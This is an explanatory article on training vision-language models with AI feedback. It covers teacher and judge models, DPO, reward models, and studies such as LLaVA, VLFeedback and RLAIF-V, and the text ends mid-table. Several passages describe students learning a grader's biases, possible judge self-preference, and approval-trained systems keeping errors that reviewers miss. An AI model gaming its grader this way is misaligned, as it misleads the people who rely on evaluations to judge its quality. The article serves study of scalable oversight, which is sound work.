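# AI feedback for vision-language models, and what happens when one model judges another

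## How one model supervises another that can see

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use such models to caption photographs, read documents and charts, and answer questions about medical scans. Developers increasingly train and test them with AI feedback, which consists of ratings, comparisons or corrections that a model writes and that are used to train that model or another. The model that supplies the feedback is the teacher, and the model that learns from it is the student. A judge is a model that scores or compares answers, whether in training or in testing. AI feedback saves a great deal of human labour, but a teacher can misread an image or answer from expectation rather than from the image, and ordinary training uses incorrect feedback in the same way as correct feedback.

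### What a vision-language model is made of

*Vision Inference Former* (2026) describes the usual design of a vision-language model as having three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of numerical vectors. A connector, usually a small network, converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then takes the converted image and the question as one sequence and produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

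The parts can differ greatly in size. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) used a connector of 50 million parameters to join an encoder of 400 million to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model of 743 billion, and trained only the connector. Most developers train the parts together for at least some of the time, but they usually start with a language model already trained on a large amount of text.

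That training lets the model answer many visual questions without the image. On MMMU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark of exam-style questions about images, Lee and colleagues' system scored 56.8% with the images and 42.3% without them, where random guessing would give 12.2%. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave frontier models of 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, visual questions with the images removed. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. Across six benchmarks, four such models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy without any images.

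Suppose a photograph shows a kitchen counter with two mugs and a toaster, and the question is "What is on the counter?" A model that answers "two mugs, a toaster and a kettle" has produced a hallucination, a statement about an image that the image does not support. The sentence is fluent, and kettles do stand on kitchen counters, which is why the error is easy to make and easy to miss. (Asadi and colleagues keep the word for invented details in a real image, and call the description of an absent image a mirage.)

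The standard training loss, which penalises a model for assigning low probability to the reference answer, only weakly discourages it from ignoring the image. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) prove that the best model that uses the image and the best model that ignores it differ in this loss by exactly $I(A;V\mid Q)$, the information that the image $V$ carries about the answer $A$ once the question $Q$ is known. This difference is close to zero when the question nearly determines the answer. They give three reasons why training then favours ignoring the image: the language model starts out far better trained than the visual pathway; the training data contain no blank or mismatched images, so no example teaches the model to decline; and people ask about pictures because they contain something noteworthy, so the model fills gaps with something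 noteworthy.

Their experiments support the point about missing examples most directly. Across 15 model configurations, their training recipe cut the rate of unsupported answers on blank and wrong images from 45–88% to 3–18%. Most of the improvement came from adding such images to the training data with "decline" as the target. When they tried a training term taken directly from the theory on its own, the rate stayed near its starting level. The recipe also made the models decline some questions about valid images.

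A better image encoder would not necessarily stop a vision-language model from hallucinating. *NoLan* (2026) tested LLaVA, an early open vision-language model, and found that its encoder could detect objects accurately by itself. When the full model hallucinated, its word probabilities were closer to those it gives for the text alone. In *When Language Overwrites Vision*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) trace the fault to the connection between vision and language, where models align image vectors so tightly with text that the vectors take on a linguistic bias that obscures fine visual detail. On either account, a judge can have the same weakness. It may be given an image of a kitchen with no kettle and still accept a description that mentions one, because kitchens usually contain kettles.

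### Why people cannot grade everything

A person looking at the kitchen photograph can reject the kettle at a glance, but collecting many such judgments is expensive. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the price of a human preference label in 2026 at about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and that of a label from a frontier model at under one cent. For images, *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports a cost of $0.004 per sample with GPT-4V as the grader, compared with $0.50 for an earlier dataset that people labelled.

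Other work is hard to check however much effort people put in. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, distinguish tasks that people judge easily even though nobody can write down the criteria, such as whether an image contains a bus, from tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. More hours of human grading help with the first kind of task but repeat the same errors on the second.

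Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising work that the supervisor cannot fully check alone. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions that stress different shortages. One concerns using a limited amount of human oversight to train AI models. The other, from Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, concerns systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. AI feedback on everyday photographs mostly relieves the shortage of human time. With a pathology slide, an ordinary grader may also lack the ability to judge the work.

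Bowman and colleagues also describe sandwiching, a way to study the problem before such systems exist. Researchers pick a task at which a model beats ordinary people but falls short of experts. The non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts check the result at the end. A simplified trial used text questions, with existing answer keys in place of experts. People who could chat with an unreliable assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The trial was small, with four participants counted per task and 100 questions each.

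More elaborate proposals include debate, in which two models argue before a judge who decides between them. According to *Comprehension Audits*, there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production. Plain AI feedback, by contrast, is routine. Having a model grade answers solves the problem of cost, but it leaves open whether the grades are right.

### Three jobs for a teacher

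The most direct way for one model to supervise another is to write its training examples. The teacher receives the kitchen photograph, or a text description of it, and writes the question and an answer, such as "Two mugs and a toaster." Text-only GPT-4 worked from descriptions when it wrote training examples for LLaVA. Training on these examples, called supervised fine-tuning, raises the probability that the student gives to each token of the answer when it receives the photograph and the question. For Lee and colleagues, Kimi K3 wrote the text of 131,072 conversations about images.

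A teacher can instead grade answers that other models have written. Suppose the student answers the kitchen question twice, once correctly and once with the kettle, and the teacher marks the correct answer as better. The result is a preference pair: two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. Comparisons of this kind are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Their method, DPO for short, trains the student on such pairs by minimising this loss:

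$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

- $x$ is the prompt, here the photograph together with the question.
- $y_w$ is the answer marked as better and $y_l$ the answer marked as worse.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over it.
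- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the student, with its current parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a fixed reference model gives to it, normally the student as it was before this stage.
- $\rho(y)$ is the ratio of those two probabilities, the student's divided by the reference model's.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the method holds the student to the reference model.
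- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Each ratio is the probability the student now assigns to an answer divided by the probability it assigned before training. At the start both ratios equal 1, so their logarithms are 0 and the loss for the pair is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the correct answer and halves that of the kettle answer, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to about 0.63. The loss falls only when the answer the teacher preferred becomes more probable relative to the other.

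Rafailov and colleagues show that a pair of answers produces a larger training step when the student currently ranks them in the opposite order to the label. With accurate labels, this concentrates training on the student's mistakes. But if the teacher has marked the kettle answer as better, training pushes a student that has moved towards the faithful answer back more strongly, because the formula doesn't account for whether the label matches the photograph.

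The remaining job is to supply the reward during reinforcement learning. The student generates new answers, each answer is scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score may come from a rule, a judge, or a reward model, which is a separate network trained on preference pairs to give each answer a single number. A common method assumes that the probability of one answer beating another is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their rewards, and trains the network to give preferred answers higher rewards. When people supply the preference pairs, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

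The student then maximises its average reward minus $\beta$ times a measure of how far its answers have drifted from the reference model's. The penalty limits this drift because a reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from. DPO starts from the same objective. Rafailov and colleagues solve it for the reward, which equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio $\rho$ in the loss above, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when two answers are compared. In its usual form, DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs and needs no separate reward model, while reinforcement learning keeps scoring the student's newest answers.

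For the kitchen photograph, the student might write eight answers, three of which mention a kettle that isn't there. A judge that reads the picture correctly gives those three a reward of 0 and the other five a reward of 1. The group-based methods now in use compare each reward with the group's average, here 0.625, so training makes the five correct answers more likely and the three others less likely. If the judge gives all eight the same score, every answer equals the average and the student learns nothing from them. If the judge scores the answers with the kettle higher because they are fuller, the student learns to mention a kettle that isn't there.

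Lee and colleagues used this arrangement for mathematics problems that they had turned into images, with eight answers to each problem. Half of the reward depended on whether GPT-5.6 Luna judged that the final answer matched a reference. The same model had produced the reference answers by solving the problems from the images, during an audit that removed unsuitable problems.

### How a teacher's fault reaches the student

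A student model can copy its teacher's faults. If the teacher's written answer mentions a kettle that isn't in the image, the student is trained to produce that word too. The student can also pick up the teacher's writing habits, even when no single statement is false. Asadi and colleagues found that language models leave biases in the questions they generate, and that these biases are among the cues that let other models answer without an image. Training experiments are the most direct evidence on copying, because researchers can change the teacher or its data, keep the student the same, and measure what the student gets wrong. Each experiment establishes cause and effect for one combination of teacher, student and data. It needs a test with trustworthy labels and preferably a run without the images, because models can get many answers right without seeing them.

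Training can also give the student an error that the teacher would not make in its own answers. The student makes the error occasionally, the teacher scores it too highly when acting as judge, and training makes it common. Li and colleagues acknowledge a risk of this sort in their dataset, where GPT-4V may have favoured wordy but inaccurate answers. Bowkis and colleagues argue more generally that, in AI research assessed by human reviewers, training for approval removes the errors reviewers catch and leaves those they miss. The same reasoning applies when the reviewer is a model, although it is an argument rather than a measured result.

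Tests of judges are relevant to selection because they show which errors a judge accepts or prefers. They can establish that a judge is biased, but not how strongly a student trained on its scores would learn the bias. Reinforcement learning experiments can show this if researchers track both the reward and an independent measure of quality and check whether they diverge.

Finally, a fault can be repeated over generations when a student becomes the next teacher. Developers already build models this way. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes using models from the previous Qwen2.5-VL series to rewrite image captions for the new model, filter its training questions and answers, and act as judges during its reinforcement learning. An error common to the older series could have entered the new model through any of these three steps. As a counterweight, the team used tasks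 with checkable answers, such as reading complex clock faces and counting objects in unexpected numbers, to remove false expectations that fine-tuning had instilled. The report shows how errors could be passed on, but it doesn't show that they grew in the process. Following a fault through many generations of large models would be very expensive, so researchers have to rely heavily on theory and simulation, whose conclusions are only as good as their assumptions about what each generation inherits and what new evidence it receives.

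Debate and cross-checking apply to all three routes, since they test whether another model can expose a fault before it reaches the student. Their value depends on the models making different mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues warn that shared weights, data and training processes make AI systems' outputs more correlated than those of different people. For example, two models that learned about kitchens from the same text may both wrongly report the kettle.

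## Training experiments with a stronger model as teacher

In the earliest of these experiments, the teacher could not see images. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, wanted their model LLaVA to hold a conversation about a photograph, so they needed many questions and answers about photographs. GPT-4 could write these quickly, but the version available to researchers accepted only text, and *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) notes that no strong teacher able to read images was publicly available. Liu and colleagues therefore described each image to GPT-4 in words and numbers.

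### How GPT-4 taught LLaVA from captions

The descriptions came from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with human annotations. Each photograph has several short captions and a list of bounding boxes, each giving an object's name and the position of a rectangle around it. One photograph shows travellers loading a car in an underground car park. Its captions include "People try to fit all of their luggage in an SUV", and one of its boxes is "person: [0.681, 0.242, 0.774, 0.694]". The numbers give the rectangle's edges as fractions of the image's width and height.

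GPT-4 used this input to write a conversation, a description and a reasoning exercise. The conversation begins with a question about the type of vehicle, and the answer is a black SUV. In the description, three people are packing for a trip, one on the left, one in the middle and one on the right. The reasoning exercise is about the challenges these people face, mainly fitting every suitcase and backpack into the car. GPT-4 phrased all of this as if it were looking at the picture. The only human annotation the researchers added was a few handwritten examples to show GPT-4 the format.

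The finished dataset had 158,000 examples on about 80,000 images: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 descriptions and 77,000 reasoning exercises. During training, the student received each photograph with the text GPT-4 had written from captions alone, and learned to connect its image encoder's output with that text.

Liu and colleagues tested LLaVA on 90 questions about 30 other COCO photographs. Text-only GPT-4 wrote a reference answer to each question from the captions and boxes, then scored its own answer and LLaVA's from 1 to 10. LLaVA earned 85.1% of the reference score, while the same model without the GPT-4 data earned 21.5%. On a harder set of 24 varied images, for which people had written detailed descriptions, LLaVA earned 67.3% and BLIP-2, an earlier vision-language model, earned 38.1%. LLaVA did much better on that set's reasoning questions (81.7%) than on its requests for a detailed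 description (52.5%), which depend more directly on seeing. It also wrongly answered yes when asked whether there was strawberry yogurt in a refrigerator that held yogurt and strawberries.

### Errors in data from a teacher that cannot see

A caption records what its writer found worth mentioning. It may leave out the colour of a suitcase or the direction someone is facing, so a text-only teacher that writes about such a detail has to guess. *To See is to Believe* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2023) shows examples from LLaVA's training data in which GPT-4 answered questions about colour and location wrongly.

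Estimates of how common these errors are depend on what is counted and who checks. *HalluciDoctor* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that 28.1% of the sentences in LLaVA's data mention an object that is not in the image, 36.0% give a wrong relation between objects, and 33.7% give a wrong attribute such as colour or size. These figures include some mistakes by the object detector and image-text matching model used to fill gaps in the annotations. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports a human check of *LRV-Instruction*, a similar dataset that GPT-4 wrote from captions and bounding boxes. Ten expert annotators looked at 500 examples and found 85% of the answers acceptable, which implies about 60,000 unacceptable answers in a dataset of 400,000. Part of the gap between the two estimates arises because an acceptable answer could still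 contain a small error.

Yu and colleagues also examined whether the errors pass to student models. When they trained MiniGPT-4, another early vision-language model, on LLaVA's data, its general benchmark score rose, but it also hallucinated more. They then removed suspect statements from the data and added examples that break up common pairings of objects, such as cars with roads. This reduced hallucinations by 44.6% relative to LLaVA. Because they changed the training data, the experiment is good evidence that errors pass from the teacher's text to the student. It is harder to tell how much of the reduction came from correcting those errors, because cleaning also shortened the average training answer from 96.1 to 87.8 words, and shorter answers give a student fewer chances to invent something.

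### GPT-4V, a teacher that can see

GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could read images, already existed when Liu and colleagues did their work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the company finished training it in 2022, gave a few outside testers access in March 2023 and released it broadly that September. OpenAI fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

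OpenAI used a text model for one narrow task in GPT-4V's safety training. It took harmful requests from an existing text dataset and had GPT-4 pick the two most harmful short phrases in each. OpenAI then replaced those phrases with pictures from the web, so that a word like "kill" might become a photograph of a knife, and people reviewed the results and discarded the poor ones. Training on these prompts taught GPT-4V to refuse requests that look harmless when the text or the image is taken alone. In OpenAI's internal tests afterwards, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice. OpenAI also built automatic evaluations of refusals, but it doesn't describe using a model to grade answers during training.

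The same document lists faults that matter in a teacher. Testers found that GPT-4V could miss text and mathematical symbols in an image and fail to recognise positions and colours. A tester from Be My Eyes, an organisation that makes tools for blind people, said the model had confidently reported a menu item that did not exist. Its advice could also change with the order of the images it received.

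Once GPT-4V was available, researchers could replace a teacher that worked from captions with one that saw the images. Wang and colleagues did this with LLaVA-1.5, an improved LLaVA, keeping the student's design but replacing GPT-4's examples with ones that GPT-4V wrote while looking at the images. The larger of two students improved on two tests graded by GPT-4, rising from 70.7 to 76.7 on LLaVA's harder test set and from 35.4 to 40.2 on MM-Vet, a set of open-ended questions. On POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the image and checks the answers against fixed labels, the larger student's score fell from 85.9 to 85.3 and the smaller student's from 85.9 to 84.0. GPT-4V wrote richer answers, and GPT-4 rated the larger student more highly after training on them, but neither student got better at identifying which objects were present.

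### VLFeedback and Silkie

Li and colleagues used GPT-4V to grade other models' answers. Their dataset, VLFeedback, has 82,400 instructions about 67,000 images. They collected the instructions from existing datasets of conversations, academic tasks, medical images and documents, and added red-teaming prompts, which are meant to provoke harmful answers. Some of the instructions came from LLaVA's data, so the text-only teacher had written them.

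For each instruction, at least four models, picked at random from a pool of 12, each wrote an answer. The pool included several versions of LLaVA, the open model Qwen-VL-Chat, and GPT-4V itself. GPT-4V then received the image, the instruction and four answers in a single request. It rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, visual faithfulness (agreement with the image) and ethical considerations, and explained its ratings in writing. Li and colleagues put the cost at about 1/45 of human annotation, but the per-sample prices they list work out to about 1/125.

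To turn ratings into preference pairs, Li and colleagues averaged the three scores and marked the answer with the higher average as better. This can favour an answer that contains a hallucination. Suppose a detailed description of a kitchen mentions a kettle that isn't there, and GPT-4V gives it 5 for helpfulness, 4 for faithfulness and 5 on the third criterion. A correct but sparse description gets 3, 5 and 5. The first wins by 4.67 to 4.33, so DPO trains the student to prefer it even though GPT-4V rated it less faithful. Li and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may not be the best way to combine the scores. They also found that the helpfulness and faithfulness ratings had very similar distributions, and suggest that GPT-4V's view of an answer's helpfulness influenced its judgement of whether the answer matched the image.

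Li and colleagues checked the grades against human judgments on 200 random comparisons. GPT-4V agreed with the human annotators 76% of the time, as often as the annotators agreed with each other. On 200 red-teaming comparisons, GPT-4V agreed with the annotators 71% of the time, and they agreed with each other 69% of the time. With samples this small, each percentage could easily be off by several points. Equal agreement also doesn't mean that GPT-4V and people make the same kind of mistake. Differences in taste between people may average out over thousands of pairs, but a grader that repeatedly misreads small text pushes the student in the same direction every time. Among the disagreements between GPT-4V and people, Li and colleagues found cases in which GPT-4V had misjudged the image.

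GPT-4V gave its own answers an average of 4.70, well above the 3.95 it gave the runner-up, LLaVA-1.5-7B. GPT-4V was very likely the strongest model in the pool, so its high score alone isn't evidence of self-preference, but the ratings can't rule it out either. Oddly, LLaVA-1.5-13B averaged only 3.06, far below the 7B version, although Wang and colleagues list higher scores for the 13B version on most of the benchmarks they report. The problem could be in the grades or in how the 13B model produced its answers.

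Li and colleagues then trained Qwen-VL-Chat on the pairs with DPO and named the resulting model Silkie. Silkie did better than Qwen-VL-Chat on all six measures.

| Test | Who or what scores the answers | Qwen-VL-Chat | Silkie |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME, perception | Fixed answers | 1439.1 | 1539.6 |
| MME, cognition | Fixed answers | 362.5 | 397.1 |
| MathVista, mathematics with images | Fixed answers | 40.0 | 42.5 |
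| MMMU, exam-style questions | Fixed answers | 35.9 | 37.4 |
| MM-Vet, open-ended questions | GPT-4 | 45.7 | 49.9 |
| MMHal-Bench, hallucination | GPT-4 | 2.89 | 3.02 |

Li and colleagues give the two MME gains, 6.9% and 9.5%, as their main result. Silkie's score on MMHal-Bench rose only slightly, but its answers were also longer (27.3 words on average, compared with 22.3), and longer answers normally contain more hallucinations.

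Two control runs help explain where the gains came from. Both ignored the ratings. One always marked the longest answer as better, and the other always marked GPT-4V's answer as better. Both students fell below the untrained Qwen-VL-Chat on MME perception, to 1333.5 and 1210.0. The ratings therefore contained useful information that neither length nor authorship could provide. Another run trained the student to copy GPT-4V's answers directly. This student did slightly better than Silkie on MME perception (1582.5) and MM-Vet (50.7), but got worse at MathVista and MMMU.

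Training on all of VLFeedback made no significant difference to safety, because too few of the examples came from red-teaming. Li and colleagues used DPO to train a separate model on the red-teaming examples alone, which raised the average safety score from 5.71 to 7.19. Most of the improvement was in resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. That score rose from 2.14 to 5.31. The model's perception did not get worse, with an MME score of 1450.9.

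### Critiques and labels by type

DPO uses only the ranking of two answers, so GPT-4V's written reasons had no effect on Silkie. Other researchers have changed the form of the teacher's feedback. In DRESS, Chen, Sikka and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write its feedback in ordinary language, to improve both the student's answers and its ability to hold a conversation. In FGAIF, Jing and Du (2024) used labels that separate types of hallucination, such as an invented object, a wrong colour or a wrong relation. For the kitchen photograph, the teacher could write that there is no kettle beside the toaster, or label the kettle as an invented object. Either gives the student more information than a ranking, provided the teacher detects the mistake. RLAIF-V dropped the requirement that the teacher be stronger than the student.

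### Projects that chose human labels

Some developers have paid people to do this work even though models are much cheaper. Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Molmo and PixMo*, did so to avoid relying on proprietary models. The strongest open models of the time learned from data that proprietary models had written, which made them in effect copies of those models and left researchers without the knowledge of how to build a good one from scratch. For their model Molmo, annotators described each image aloud for 60 to 90 seconds. People gave more detail when speaking than when typing, and the recordings proved that they hadn't pasted in a model's answer. The collection covers 712,000 images, with captions that average 196 words, compared with 11 in COCO.

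A text-only language model still turned the transcripts into clean captions and wrote 214,000 question-and-answer pairs from them. GPT-4 had done something similar for LLaVA, but from much less detailed descriptions. Adding the pairs barely changed Molmo's average over 11 benchmarks, which was 77.0 without them and 76.9 with them.

To compare human and model teachers, Deitke and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4V, caption the same images, and trained another student on those captions with the same recipe. This student averaged 77.5 on the benchmarks, against 76.9 for the one trained on human captions, but scored lower on a measure of how accurate and complete its own captions were (52.9 against 54.1). People who compared the two students' answers preferred those of the student taught by GPT-4o 55% of the time, excluding ties. Human captions thus brought no clear gain in performance,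 but this does not affect the argument from independence.

The choice of images mattered more in these experiments than the choice of teacher. Training on a different set of 158,000 images, captioned by GPT models, gave a caption score of only 36.3, while training on 178,000 of Molmo's images with human captions gave 51.6. Anyone comparing a finished human-labelled dataset with a finished AI-labelled one can easily mistake the effect of the images for the effect of the labellers.

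Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) used human annotators for *MM-RLHF* for the sake of quality. They argue that ranking good answers about an image requires fine perception that models lack, and they report that GPT-4o was significantly worse than human experts at comparing answers. More than 50 annotators worked for two months to produce 120,000 preference pairs. Questions that called for long answers took over eight minutes each on average. The annotators also did work that a grader limited to scoring cannot do. When all the answers to a question were equally poor, they wrote a correct one, and when all were equally good, they added errors to one to make a worse example. The effort was unusually large. *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025), a survey, lists 10,000 human-labelled examples for LLaVA-RLHF, an early reinforcement learning project, and 1,400 for RLHF-V, a dataset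 about hallucination.

Zhang and colleagues used their data to train a reward model that writes a critique before it gives a score. When trained on rankings alone, the model put every pair of answers in the right order for about 50% of questions. Training on the annotators' short written reasons added 5 percentage points, and using versions of those reasons that a model had expanded brought the total gain to 17 points. The figure rose to about 90% when the researchers supplied the human critique at test time and the model only had to turn it into a score, so most of the difficulty lay in noticing what was wrong with an answer. The reward model also beat GPT-4o by a wide margin on the researchers' own test of 170 pairs, but that test came from the same annotation project as the training data, which favours a model trained on those annotators' judgements.

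Li and colleagues compared AI labels with human labels by training one student on RLHF-V's 1,400 human-labelled examples and another on AI-labelled pairs from 1,400 VLFeedback prompts. The AI-labelled pairs helped more with perception and open-ended questions, and the human-labelled examples helped more with hallucination. However, the two sets also differed in their prompts and purpose. Both were small, since in another experiment Li and colleagues saw almost no change in performance until they used at least 20% of VLFeedback, or about 16,000 instructions.

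More recent evidence concerns labels for tests. *MME-Safety* (2026) compares GPT-4o with the majority vote of 35 human annotators and gives the results as Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. GPT-4o matched the majority on how harmful an example was 93.89% of the time, with a kappa of 0.901. Across nine labels for models' answers, agreement averaged 92.35% and kappa averaged 0.790. Correcting for chance matters most when one label dominates. Nearly all the answers were relevant, for example, so kappa for relevance was only 0.630 even though agreement was high. By the same formula, the 76% agreement in VLFeedback would give a kappa of about 0.52 if chance agreement on a choice between two answers is 50%.

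GPT-4o can do well in *MME-Safety* and poorly in MM-RLHF because sorting examples into broad safety categories is easier than choosing between two good descriptions of the same image. A majority vote also removes some of the noise in individual human judgements. Neither project trained two students on the same examples, one with human labels and one with GPT-4o's. The Molmo captions remain the closest thing to such a test.

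In 2026 developers use both kinds of teacher. Lee and colleagues used Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Luna, while the Qwen team used its own earlier models. Molmo's developers still pay human annotators, and *Molmo2* (2026) calls the data they produce crucial. Much of the published evidence is based on GPT-4V, which is several generations old. A current teacher probably misreads fewer images, so the error rates from 2023 shouldn't be assumed to apply to it.

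### When the teacher is also the examiner

A more accurate teacher doesn't remove a weakness in how researchers have measured success. Suppose a grader gives an answer the score $g = q + b$, where $q$ is the answer's real quality and $b$ is whatever the grader rewards beyond quality, such as length or a familiar style. Training on that grader's preferences tends to raise $g$. If the same grader then marks the test, researchers observe

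$$\Delta g = \Delta q + \Delta b,$$

where $\Delta$ stands for the change from before training to after. A student that has improved and a student that has only learned the grader's taste can show the same gain. A different examiner helps to the extent that its taste differs from the teacher's, and two models from one family may have much of it in common. Measurements of self-preference bear on how much.

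LLaVA's first test is the extreme case, because GPT-4 wrote the training data, the reference answers and the scores, and the test questions came from the same procedure as the training examples. As judge, GPT-4 saw only captions and boxes, so it couldn't confirm a true detail that the captions left out. The rise from 21.5% to 85.1% is too large to be explained by GPT-4's taste alone, and much of it must come from LLaVA learning to answer the question it was asked. But the 85.1% score doesn't measure how well LLaVA saw the images. A judge can sometimes improve accuracy without seeing the images at all. When Liu and colleagues let text-only GPT-4 settle the cases in which its answer differed from LLaVA's on a set of school science questions, accuracy on the questions with images rose from 88.00% to 88.99%, because some of those questions don't need the image.

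The evidence for Silkie is better, since four of its six gains are on tests with fixed answers, where a GPT model's preferences don't affect what counts as correct. These tests have their own bias, because scores can also depend on following format instructions. The student that learned always to prefer GPT-4V's answers did badly on MME partly because it wrote detailed replies where the test required a set format. The hallucination result in the table depends on GPT-4's grading, and hallucination is the fault most likely to come from a teacher that misreads images.

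Wang and colleagues found clear gains on tests graded by GPT-4 and a small loss on POPE, which uses fixed labels. This could be a sign of imitation, but Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern after training on human preferences. The larger of their LLaVA students raised its win rate on WildVision, a test of open-ended conversation graded by GPT-4o, from 15.2% to 37.2%. On the hardest version of POPE it gained 0.6 points. On MMHal-Bench its average score rose from 3.22 to 4.08, while the share of answers with a hallucination stayed at 38.54%. GPT-4o had written some of the answers that the annotators ranked, so the student may have picked up a little of its style. A simpler explanation is that preference training mostly makes answers fuller and more helpful, whoever supplies the preferences, and that this raises scores on open-ended tests but not on yes-or-no questions about objects.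 A gap between the two kinds of test is a reason to suspect imitation of the grader, but confirming it requires examiners from outside the teacher's family, preferably people looking at the images.

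## Training experiments with an equal, or the model itself, as teacher

Reinforcement learning needs new grades at every step, and each grade from a stronger teacher costs money. *Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that using a proprietary judge would more than double its training cost. Having the student grade its own work lengthened a 20-step run only from about 10.5 hours to 13. The strongest graders also have closed weights. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that copying a closed model's judgments teaches researchers nothing about how to produce good feedback with open models. Molmo's developers objected to copying a closed model's captions for a similar reason. Developers of the strongest model available also have no stronger one to use as a teacher.

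Simply replacing GPT-4V with an open model doesn't work. When Yu and colleagues asked an open model for one overall score per answer, the student they trained on those scores hallucinated almost as often as before. RLAIF-V therefore gives the open model an easier grading task.

### RLAIF-V, step by step

The student first answers the same prompt several times with only the random seed changed, so the answers share a vocabulary and a style. If one answer in a pair came from GPT-4V instead, training could make that answer more likely by teaching the student to sound like GPT-4V, whatever the image contained.

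A text-only language model then splits each answer into single factual claims and leaves out opinions. Yu and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, for this step. The same model turns each claim into a yes-or-no question, so that "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?" An open vision-language model receives the image and the question, and the researchers record the probabilities it gives to "yes" and to "no". A claim counts as rejected if "no" is more probable. The score of an answer $y$ is minus the number of its rejected claims:

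$$S(y) = -\,\big|\{\,c \in y : p_{\text{no}}(c) > p_{\text{yes}}(c)\,\}\big|$$

Suppose the student describes the kitchen photograph twice. Answer A is "Two mugs stand beside a toaster on a wooden counter", and answer B is "Two mugs stand beside a toaster and a black kettle". With invented probabilities, the grading could look like this:

| Question | Appears in | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
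| Are there two mugs? | A and B | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Is there a toaster beside the mugs? | A and B | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| Is the counter wooden? | A | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Is there a black kettle? | B | 0.22 | 0.75 |

Answer A scores 0 and answer B scores −1, so A becomes the preferred answer in a preference pair. If the grader had accepted the claim about the kettle, both answers would have scored 0 and the method would have produced no pair, leaving the student's error uncorrected. If it had also wrongly rejected the claim about the wooden counter, B would have been preferred and DPO would have made the student more likely to mention the kettle.

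Yu and colleagues keep at most two pairs per prompt. Very short answers contain less for the grader to reject, so they also drop pairs where the preferred answer is very short, until preferred and rejected answers differ in length by less than a word on average. After a round of DPO, the updated student answers 4,000 prompts, the grader scores the new answers, and training continues on the new pairs. They ran four rounds. Grading took far more computing time than training, about 50 hours compared with 8 for the larger of their two students.

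### A 12B model that graded itself

LLaVA-NeXT, a bigger open model with 34 billion parameters, graded the smaller student, LLaVA-1.5-7B. In the other experiment, Yu and colleagues used OmniLMM, an open model with 12 billion parameters, as both student and grader.

On Object HalBench, which tests for invented objects in detailed image descriptions, the share of OmniLMM's descriptions with at least one such object fell from 19.4% to 4.5%, compared with 13.6% for GPT-4V. People also checked 146 answers for hallucinations of any kind. The share with a hallucination fell from 52.7% (about 77 answers) to 35.6% (52), compared with 45.9% (67) for GPT-4V. The human evaluation is the better evidence because no model did the grading, but a lead of 15 answers over GPT-4V is small for a sample of that size.

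Despite its fewer hallucinations, OmniLMM was still weaker than GPT-4V overall. When GPT-4 judged the two models' answers from detailed written descriptions of the images, the trained OmniLMM had a win rate of 58.1% on trustworthiness but only 28.3% overall. Its score on MMStar, a test of general ability, rose from 39.7 to 40.9, while GPT-4V scored 50.4.

A model can correct itself with no new information because writing a description and checking one claim are different tasks. Midway through a sentence about a kitchen, the words already written make "kettle" likely. Asking about the kettle separately removes that context, so the model may answer correctly. This would also explain why LLaVA-1.5-7B ended up inventing objects in fewer descriptions than its own grader did (10.5% against 12.6%). Self-feedback of this kind can remove errors that a model makes when writing but recognises when asked,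 though not misreadings that recur in both tasks.

Splitting answers into claims made the largest difference in the ablations, which change one part of a method at a time. The table shows results with LLaVA-1.5-7B as the student.

| Source of feedback | Pairs that people agreed with | Descriptions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 54.5% |
| Open model, one overall score | 66.7% | 53.1% |
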